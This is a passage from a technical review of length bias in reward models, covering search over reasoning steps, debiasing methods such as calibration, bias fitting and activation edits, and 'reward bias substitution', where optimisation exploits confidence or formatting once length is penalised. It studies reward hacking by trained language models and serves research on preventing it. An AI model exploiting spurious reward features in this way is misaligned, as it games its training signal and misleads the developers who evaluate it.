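They consider a pool of $n$ candidates with one correct step, whose true quality is $\Delta$ higher than that of the others. If the scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best-scoring wrong step gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ from luck. This gain exceeds the correct step's lead once the pool is larger than

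$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The limit is about 8 candidates when the lead is twice the noise and 91 when it is three times the noise. The formula for this limit does not include length. In the paper's experiments, widening the search to four partial solutions raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points with a process reward model. With perplexity as the score, accuracy fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for two of the three language models.

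Dalal and colleagues present the limit as the point beyond which search may do harm, but, as with best-of-N, this kind of noise alone cannot make selection worse than chance. That can happen only if wrong steps score higher on average or have more variable errors. One possible cause is that long, predictable steps appear to get better perplexity scores, so length may have affected their results after all.

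Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, extend the argument to a whole solution. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. Its score is its true value plus a bounded bias and an independent normal error. A search that keeps only the top candidate fails if a non-viable candidate outscores every viable one. For any number $a$, the probability of this is at least

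$$\Phi(a)^{n_+}\Big[1 - \Phi\big(a + \Gamma/\sigma\big)^{n_-}\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of viable and non-viable candidates, and $\Gamma$ is the largest lead any viable candidate has over a non-viable one before noise. The first factor is the probability that all the viable candidates' errors stay below a cutoff. The bracket is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate has an error large enough to pass them anyway.

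With 16 candidates, and viable ones leading the rest by twice the noise in the scores, the search fails at least 20% of the time if only one candidate is viable and at least 2% of the time if four are. The same scorer is therefore much riskier with a weak language model, which produces few viable steps. Keeping several candidates helps, because the search then fails only if several non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones by chance in the same round.

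These risks compound over the rounds. If each step carries a 2% risk of losing the last viable candidate, the search has failed by step 10 in 18% of cases and by step 40 in 55%. Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise itself stays the same or shrinks with depth, since the outcome becomes clearer near the end. This matches measurements by Cinquin and colleagues, who found that step scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 close to the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. They describe this as reliability falling with depth, but they measure depth back from the end, so the early scores are the less reliable ones.

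Long solutions are riskier because they involve more rounds of selection, even if the scorer is not biased toward any length. However, unguided solutions also accumulate mistakes, so the bound does not show that guidance makes matters worse. The argument also assumes that mistakes are irreversible, whereas many recent reasoning models can detect an error and backtrack, so very few partial solutions cannot be corrected.

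As a remedy, Joo and Klabjan propose maximin search, which keeps candidates that score well and differ from one another. Similar candidates probably share the same scoring error, so keeping several of them is risky. If $s_i$ is the score of candidate $i$ and $K_{ij}$ the similarity between two candidates, from 0 to 1, the program keeps the set that maximises

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

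where $B$ reflects how unreliable the scores are. Suppose two nearly identical candidates score 0.90 and 0.89, and a quite different one scores 0.85. With $B = 0.2$, the two similar ones are worth 1.39 together, while the first and third are worth 1.47, so the program keeps the more varied pair.

Joo and Klabjan report that this improved ordinary step-level beam search by 17–35% on average. These are relative gains, and they depend heavily on two AIME competition sets of 30 problems each. For one language model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 4.4% to 8.9%, a relative gain of 102% but little more than one extra problem solved. The gains on MATH-500 were between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points. The averages calculated from the paper's results table are also lower than those reported, at 3–28% depending on the language model and the number of samples.

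Maximin search does not correct for length. Joo and Klabjan score a partial solution by averaging its step rewards, the same rule under which trivial steps raised the score from 0.75 to 0.91. If filler steps score well, they can raise the scores of two very different solutions.

### Stopping when the reward peaks

Long solutions can also get worse as they go on, regardless of any length bias in the scorer. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied language models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. They found that beam search with a process reward model did not consistently beat methods without one. They attribute this to the expected quality of the steps, which either rose to a peak and then fell or declined from the start.

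Their method, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, ends the search when it detects the peak. It uses z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a step's reward lies from the average of nearby rewards. This local comparison needs no fixed threshold, which would be difficult to choose because hard problems tend to have lower rewards throughout. On several mathematics benchmarks and with models of different sizes, early stopping beat both ordinary guided beam search and the methods without a process reward model.

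A falling reward may mean that the reasoning is getting worse, or that the process reward model was trained on few texts that long and scores them unreliably. Stopping can help in both cases, since further search would either extend bad reasoning or rely on bad scores. It works less well against filler that scores well. In the daps and baps example, the reward peaked at 0.92 when the answer appeared and stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 for the next six steps, so a rule that stops search only after a clear drop would not have cut off the filler.

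## Can a length preference be removed from a reward model?

Developers can train a reward model to rely less on length, or they can correct a finished one by adjusting its scores or editing its internal calculations. Either way, they have to separate bias from the higher rewards that longer answers sometimes deserve, and they can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

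The simplest correction is to apply CoLD's length penalty for reasoning steps to whole answers. Subtracting $\alpha$ points per token removes the bias exactly if the bias adds $\alpha$ points per token at every length. Suppose a developer finds that rewards rise by 0.01 points per token, but 0.004 of that reflects better content. Subtracting the full 0.01 would overcorrect, taking 1.2 deserved points from an answer that is 300 tokens longer.

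The right $\alpha$ also differs between reward models, because they use different scales. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied the same penalty, 0.001 points per character, to two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX. Each model picked the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Without the penalty, the best answer was longer than the worst in 55% of GRM's pairs and 63% of FsfairX's. With the penalty, this fell to 26% and 41%. The penalty reversed both models' preference for longer answers, and GRM, whose original preference was weaker, ended up much further from neutral.

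A straight-line penalty also assumes that the bias grows at a constant rate with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that rewards rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.005 points per token removes only half the bias among answers of up to 100 tokens. It also lowers the score of a 400-token answer by 1.5 points relative to a 100-token one, even though the bias adds the same amount to both.

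### Fitting the curve

Post-hoc calibration, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates the shape of the relationship from data. A developer scores a large set of answers and plots reward against length. To estimate the typical reward at a given length, the program takes the answers closest to that length, for example the nearest third of the set, and fits a line that gives the closest ones the most weight. It repeats the fit a few times so that outliers count less. The estimates form a curve $\hat b$, which the program subtracts:

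$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,\hat b(|y|)$$

The method needs no retraining and no preference labels. It assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, the fitted curve includes some of their quality, and subtracting the curve removes it. Users can strengthen or weaken the correction by changing the constant $\gamma$, which is normally 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the method's inventors got the best accuracy on RewardBench with a value of about 1.4. That subtracts more than the whole fitted curve, so the most accurate setting on a benchmark need not be neutral towards length.

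Shinoda and colleagues tested the penalty and the calibration on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. In the Easy pairs, the better answer has the more attractive style (including length and formatting), while in the Hard pairs the worse answer has it. A reward model that ignored style should be about equally accurate on both.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
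| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Calibration made GRM almost neutral but reversed FsfairX's bias, leaving FsfairX 20 points less accurate when the better answer was the more attractive one. FsfairX's overall accuracy did not change, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the reversal.

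### Training the reward model to ignore length

ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The second head supplies the quality score. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that ODIN brought the quality head's correlation with length close to zero with little loss of accuracy. However, it cites a 2025 study by Bu, Huo and colleagues in which separating the heads lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Because some questions call for long answers, Bu and colleagues' method adjusts the reward based on an analysis of each prompt.

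A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line trend. A reward that rises up to 200 tokens and then falls can have no correlation with length and still strongly favour 200-token answers. The bias-fitting method of Zhao and colleagues is meant to remove such curves too. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model $r$ on preference pairs, which leaves it with a length bias.
2. Train a small network $f$, which receives only the number of tokens, to produce outputs that correlate as strongly as possible with the rewards. It learns the shape of the bias.
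3. Continue training the reward model on the preference pairs while pushing its correlation with $f$ towards zero. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, f(|y|)\big)\big|$$

The first term is the usual loss on preference pairs, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. During this stage, training alternates between the reward model and the small network every eight steps, so that $f$ can find any remaining length pattern. If no function of length correlates with the reward, the average reward is the same at every length.

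Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives their results for reward models built on Gemma2-9B. The first two columns show how often the reward model agreed with the human choice. The last two describe the answers it picked in best-of-8. Win rates are against the same language model's ordinary outputs.

| Method | Agreement, preferred answer longer | Agreement, preferred answer shorter | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens |
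|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 158 |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63.5% | 168 |
| Bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 123 |

Overall agreement stayed between 66% and 68% for all four because gains on one kind of pair offset losses on the other. With Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting also had the highest length-controlled win rate, at 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for the uncorrected model.

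It is sensible to aim for a reward model that agrees with annotators about as often when they choose the longer answer as when they choose the shorter one, but meeting that target doesn't prove the model is neutral about length. If the longer answer is usually clearly better when annotators choose it, a good reward model should agree with them more often on those pairs. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length, since people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

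### Removing length from the activations

The method of Fein and colleagues works inside a finished reward model. Just before the model outputs its reward, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, the activation vector $h$. Fein and colleagues average this vector over long answers and over short answers to the same questions, subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length 1. The resulting vector $p$ points in the direction that distinguishes long answers from short ones. They then remove that component from every answer's activation:

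$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

They use $\alpha = 1$ for length, which removes the component completely. If the last layer computes the reward as $r = w^\top h + b$, the effect on the reward is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The factor $p^\top h$ measures how strongly the activation points in the length direction, and $w^\top p$ measures how much the reward depends on that direction. Suppose $w^\top p$ is 0.5, and $p^\top h$ is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The long answer then loses $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ points, and the short one loses $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. In a reward model that penalises verbosity, $w^\top p$ is negative, so the same operation adds points to long answers.

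One test used concise and verbose solutions to school mathematics problems. Before the edit, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. After the edit, it did so 81.9% and 75.5% of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. On the same benchmark, the edit raised the Allen model's pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44, as one would expect if it removed a penalty on long answers. A successful correction therefore does not always lower this correlation.

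A model may represent length in more than one direction. To check, Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long answers from short ones using the model's activations, removed the direction it had used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. They scored each classifier on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for the Allen model, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for the smallest recent model, with 0.6 billion parameters, so that model still encoded length in other directions.

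Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most with length or with one of four other features, such as bold text, and fix each at its median value. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons and mostly avoids the losses on Easy pairs that the penalty and the calibration caused. With FsfairX, though, the edit barely corrected anything. The model still scored the longer answer higher in 63% of pairs, and its accuracy on Hard pairs fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

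### Choosing the edits for each dataset

An edit that suits one set of prompts may not suit another. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare edits for seven features, including length, verbosity, formatting and sycophancy, and then choose among them for each dataset. Their method changes only $w$, the weights of the last layer.

They first train a small network to turn activations into a set of numbers, some of which each track one named feature. For length, differences in word count teach the network what to track, and rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer show it which direction means "longer". If $z_a$ is the number for feature $a$, its covariance with the activations gives a direction $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$. The edited weights are

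$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a + \epsilon}\,C_a$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The product $w^\top C_a$ equals the covariance between the reward and the feature, so $\lambda = 1$ brings that covariance almost exactly to zero on the data used to prepare the edit. For each feature, Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on validation pairs within a set limit. This rule favours strong edits and doesn't check whether the result is neutral.

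For a new dataset, the program ranks the features by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the rewards. It adds the two ranks and applies the edits with the best totals. This requires answers and their rewards, but no labels for which answers are better. In 89% of trials, the program made the same choice with 100 examples from each part of a dataset as it did with all the examples.

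Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human comparisons where style conflicts with the preferred answer, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. Using a single edit, chosen separately for each dataset, raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Always using the edit that did best on the validation data raised it by 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points, so choosing by dataset helped on every benchmark except RM-Bench.

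The first two benchmarks reward overcorrection because style favours the wrong answer in their pairs. A model that penalised attractive style would score even higher, as FsfairX did with 80.1% on Hard pairs after calibration. Results on Easy pairs would help to show whether the bias was removed or reversed.

A training experiment provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version. With the original, its answers grew from 274 to 331 words, and another AI model rated their quality at 4.29 out of 10. With the edited version, they grew to 285 words and were rated 4.53. With a small Llama model, the quality ratings were almost equal, at 4.02 and 4.01, and the edited version again led to shorter answers.

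### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A pooled correlation between length and reward covers all answers in a dataset, including answers to different prompts. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so a correction can remove the pooled correlation and make the within-prompt correlation worse. In this made-up example, prompt A is a factual question and prompt B asks for an essay. The best-fit line through the four data points rises by 0.01 reward points per token, so the correction subtracts 0.01 points for each token.

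| Prompt | Tokens | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A | 200 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| B | 300 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 400 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The correction lowers the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.93 to exactly zero, but it reverses the preference within each prompt. The longer answer scored 0.2 points higher before the correction and scores 0.8 points lower after it, so best-of-2 switches from picking the longer answer to picking the shorter one. The within-prompt correlation changes from +1 to −1, the only values possible with two answers whose rewards differ.

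This happens because the pooled slope mixes two relationships:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{V_w\, b_w + V_b\, b_b}{V_w + V_b}$$

Here $b_w$ is the slope within prompts, $b_b$ is the slope between the prompts' averages, and $V_w$ and $V_b$ measure how much length varies within and between prompts. In the example, $b_w$ is 0.002, $b_b$ is 0.012 and $V_b$ is four times $V_w$, so the pooled slope is 0.010. Subtracting it leaves a within-prompt slope of −0.008. The pooled correction is right for best-of-N only if the two slopes are equal or if average response length hardly differs between prompts.

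The slope between prompts may even be arbitrary, since training on comparisons doesn't determine a constant added to all rewards for one prompt. If both rewards for prompt B were five points lower, the ranking of answers within each prompt wouldn't change, but the pooled line would slope down by 0.01 points per token. The correction would then add 0.01 points per token, and the longer answers would lead by 1.2 points instead of 0.2.

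A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average length and reward before fitting the line, which requires several answers per prompt. In the example, this gives a slope of 0.002, and correcting for it gives the two answers to each prompt equal rewards. The pooled correlation would still be 0.89, but that doesn't affect best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

### The corrections under best-of-64

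*Reward Bias Substitution* tested post-hoc calibration and the activation edit on the five reward models from the verbosity test (the old DeBERTa model and four recent ones). A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The researchers fitted both corrections on one group of prompts and tested them on another, using $\gamma = 1$ for the calibration.

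On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and how often the corrected model's choice beat the uncorrected model's after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, activation edit | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
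| DeBERTa (old) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length was negative for all four recent models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. The activation edit moved the correlation towards zero for all five models, reducing its average magnitude from 0.10 to 0.04, and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of them. Each correlation is an average over prompts, so a preference for long answers on some prompts could cancel a preference for short answers on others.

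On GSM8K, accuracy measures success more directly than a judge's preference does.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, activation edit | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (old) | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Allen-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
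| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Here calibration made the four recent models favour longer solutions, probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards. The pooled curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would raise the rewards of longer solutions relative to shorter ones, as in the second version of the two-prompt example. The Allen model's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, or about 29 of the 807 test questions.

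The activation edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because the old DeBERTa model gained 3.6 points. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, which isn't surprising, since their rewards already hardly depended on length within a problem. Calibration also removed nearly all of DeBERTa's within-prompt correlation between reward and length, yet accuracy fell slightly. The lower correlation therefore probably doesn't fully explain DeBERTa's gain from the activation edit. The direction that the edit removed may have carried other misleading signals.

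The activation edit left the Allen model with almost no within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval, but the model's choices won only 46.2% of comparisons, the worst result in the table. This may be because the removed direction also carried information about quality.

The comparison also favours the activation edit because the edit used within-prompt differences, while the calibration used the pooled curve. Fein and colleagues found the length direction for AlpacaEval by contrasting the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. Fitting the calibration to within-prompt differences would show how much of the gap comes from editing activations and how much from comparing answers to the same prompt.

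Fein and colleagues present the same figures in their own paper, and the two papers share several authors, including Fein and Max Lamparth. The papers therefore count as one experiment, run by the inventors of one of the competing methods. Shinoda and colleagues provide separate evidence from RM-Bench that calibration can overcorrect, though they too were promoting a rival method.

Other methods also pool prompts. The bias-fitting method measures its correlation across batches of different prompts, and Liu and colleagues compute their covariances across whole datasets. Both methods still improved choices between answers to the same prompt in their own tests, but pooling could make them fail on data where harder prompts have longer answers.

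### What a length-controlled win rate can show

AlpacaEval's judge is a language model that may favour long answers, so the length-controlled version estimates how often a system would win if its answers and its opponent's were the same length. In a simplified example, a statistical model might find that the judge's log-odds of choosing the system are 0.2, plus 0.5 for every 100 tokens by which its answer is longer than its opponent's. The system would win 69% of comparisons if its answers were 120 tokens longer. Setting the length difference to zero lowers that to 55%, the length-controlled win rate.

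A high length-controlled win rate is thus evidence that a system doesn't win by length alone. But the adjustment treats everything that varies with length as bias, so it also removes credit for useful detail. Fein and colleagues point out that the adjustment is based on a pattern across all the prompts, though the effect of length may differ from prompt to prompt. A pooled calibration has the same weakness. The adjustment also doesn't completely cancel the effect of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which changing only the answer length requested from one model made its length-controlled win rate vary from 23% to 29%.

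A correction can raise the length-controlled win rate while lowering the raw one. Shinoda and colleagues used corrected reward models to label answer pairs, then trained two language models on the labels with DPO. Compared with training on uncorrected labels, the length penalty and the calibration raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight combinations but lowered the raw win rate in seven. The two rates diverged most for Llama-3-8B with the penalty on GRM's rewards, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5% and the raw win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. This model's answers averaged 1,571 characters, compared with 2,193 when trained without the penalty and 1,968 before DPO.

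The adjusted figure is the better guide if the missing 600 characters were padding, and the raw figure if they were useful detail. Scores on MT-Bench, where a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, fell in six of the eight combinations, but mostly by less than 0.2 points. That model may also be biased toward longer answers. Human readers could settle the question by comparing the long and short answers and saying whether the short ones left out anything they needed.

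## Does penalising length push exploitation onto other features?

A length penalty lowers the reward for everything that takes up tokens, including caveats and expressions of doubt. Features that need few tokens, such as a confident tone, keep almost all of their reward, so a search or training run may exploit them instead of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* named this failure, in which a developer removes one exploitable feature from a reward and optimisation exploits another instead.

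Suppose a reward model scores a hedged, accurate answer and a blunt, less accurate one. The blunt answer's reward includes 0.1 points for sounding confident. The developer subtracts 0.005 points per token.

| | Hedged answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 120 | 90 |
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Reward after the length penalty | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| The same, without the confidence bonus | 0.40 | 0.35 |

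The worse answer wins only when the penalty and the bonus are combined. This holds for any penalty between 0.0033 and 0.0067 points per token. Above 0.0067, the blunt answer would win even without the bonus, and the problem would simply be overcorrection.

### A length penalty in training

The main evidence for substitution is an experiment in which *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. For a group containing the two answers above, the average corrected reward would be 0.425, so training would favour the blunt one. Standard GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two, a lead of 0.05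 points has the same effect on training as a lead of 5.

The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the recent reward models in the earlier best-of-64 test, minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. The researchers trained with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. Each run took 600 steps on general instructions, with four answers per group and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

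| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

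In TriviaQA, the model answers factual questions in its own words, and here it also stated how likely its answer was to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test. The fifth row gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. The last row measures sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they started, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes at $\lambda = 8$. *Reward Bias Substitution* interprets these changes as pressure moving from length to confidence. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 percentage points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence.

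The size of the harm is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs probably differed a lot. The changes at $\lambda = 4$ are in the same direction but could be due to chance.

The penalty was also very strong. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points. If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted preference of 94%. There was little length exploitation to correct, since unpenalised training added only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because of the 256-token limit. The weaker penalty returned the average length to about its starting level. Clear harm appeared only with the stronger penalty, which pushed the average 22 tokens below that level. The experiment is therefore better evidence about penalties that overshoot than about well-tuned ones.

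The researchers did not test whether a reward for confidence drove the change. They cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues in which reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated more confidence but were otherwise identical. This makes the explanation plausible, but a length penalty could discourage hedging even if the reward model did not reward confidence. Repeating the training with a reward that gives no credit for stated confidence would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also did not measure whether the penalised model refused more questions, which would lower its accuracy, though they think this unlikely. The experiment used one small language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can have this side effect, but not how often it does.

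### When does a side effect count as substitution?

*Reward Bias Substitution* compares the best model under the original reward with the best model under the corrected one. It classifies the correction by its effect on true quality and on a list of "spurious" features, which don't make an answer better.

| Outcome | True quality | Spurious features other than the target |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
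| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Stays the same or falls | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

If a length correction works but the model starts exploiting another feature, developers could easily mistake the result for a full success, because the improvement hides the new problem. The next round of corrections then starts from a model that already has another bias. The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. For example, a length correction estimated from AI judges' preferences might succeed where one estimated from human preferences fails.

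The same results can get different labels depending on how the developer measures quality and which features are on the list. If the developer uses TriviaQA to measure quality and includes confidence on the list, the training experiment is a case of harmful substitution. Without confidence on the list, it is a case of overcorrection, because the sycophancy measure showed no significant change. If confidence stays on the list but the developer uses MMLU to measure quality, the substitution is harmless.

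An answer should sound confident when the model has good reason to be sure, so a rise in confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. A developer could track calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, instead of average confidence.

Taken literally, the definition would fail almost every correction, because nearly any change to a model slightly alters some other feature. The paper therefore suggests ignoring changes within the margin of statistical error. But if ten independent features are each tested at the 5% level, a correction that affects none of them still has about a 40% chance of appearing to change at least one. Testing more features makes it harder for any method to pass, unless the significance threshold is adjusted for multiple tests.

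### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers often evaluate corrections on a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in a reward model benchmark. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score based only on such a set can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer.

The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction, measure of quality and test set. Every test score is therefore identical across the four. Only the starting language models differ. In this simplified setting, features vary normally and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Subtracting $\lambda$ points per unit of length $\ell$ then changes the average value of another feature $\phi$ by

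$$\Delta_\phi = -\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, \phi)$$

where the covariance is among the starting model's own answers and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. The same formula gives the change in true quality. If longer answers are usually better, a length penalty lowers quality, and if they are usually worse, it raises quality. The four cases are as follows, with length as the targeted feature.

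| Correlation of length with a second spurious feature | Correlation of length with quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Overcorrection |

A benchmark of fixed answers contains no information about these correlations in a particular model's outputs, so it cannot predict which outcome will follow.

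In the proof's example of substitution, the second feature is positively correlated with length, so penalising length makes that feature rarer. This qualifies because the definition counts any change in the feature, but in the everyday sense, substitution would make the feature more common. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because reversing the sign of the correlation gives an example in which the feature does become more common.

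The formula also doesn't include the reward for the second feature. In this model, a length penalty raises confidence whenever confident answers tend to be short, and the size of the rise doesn't depend on whether the reward model rewards confidence. A rise in confidence after a length penalty therefore isn't enough to show that the model is exploiting a reward for confidence.

A second theorem is that developers can identify the outcome if they measure true quality and all the listed features on the outputs of both optimised models. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which classify outcomes by those measurements. The practical lesson is to test the texts that training or search produces.

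The first theorem describes what can happen, so fixed tests may still be useful in ordinary cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying accuracy. The models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance, measured with the other reward models, and 0.61 with performance after PPO training. Benchmark accuracy was a fairly good guide, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different results.

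The theorem also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them, a developer can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. The estimate becomes unreliable when training would favour answers that the starting model rarely writes.

The paper surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward biases and found none with enough evidence to establish success by its definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the decline appeared only in the survey's own retests. Twelve others reported better quality in optimised outputs but did not measure the other features needed to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the quality of optimised outputs changed. None of the 30 measured confidence in those outputs.

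The survey shows a gap in testing, not that the 30 methods failed. The twelve that improved quality may well be useful even if they also changed other features. The standard is demanding, and the paper's own best-of-64 comparison doesn't meet it because it measured no features besides length.

### Which other features can a model exploit?

Penalising length may well push exploitation onto formatting, because bold text and lists need few extra tokens. If bold markers add four tokens, a penalty of 0.005 points per token subtracts only 0.02 points. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured preferences for formatting using 200 pairs of answers for each feature. Each pair contained an answer with the feature and the same answer with only that feature removed. A scorer that ignored formatting would choose each version about half the time.

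| Scorer | Chose the version with bold text | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias, a debiased version of FsfairX | 77.5% | 84.0% |

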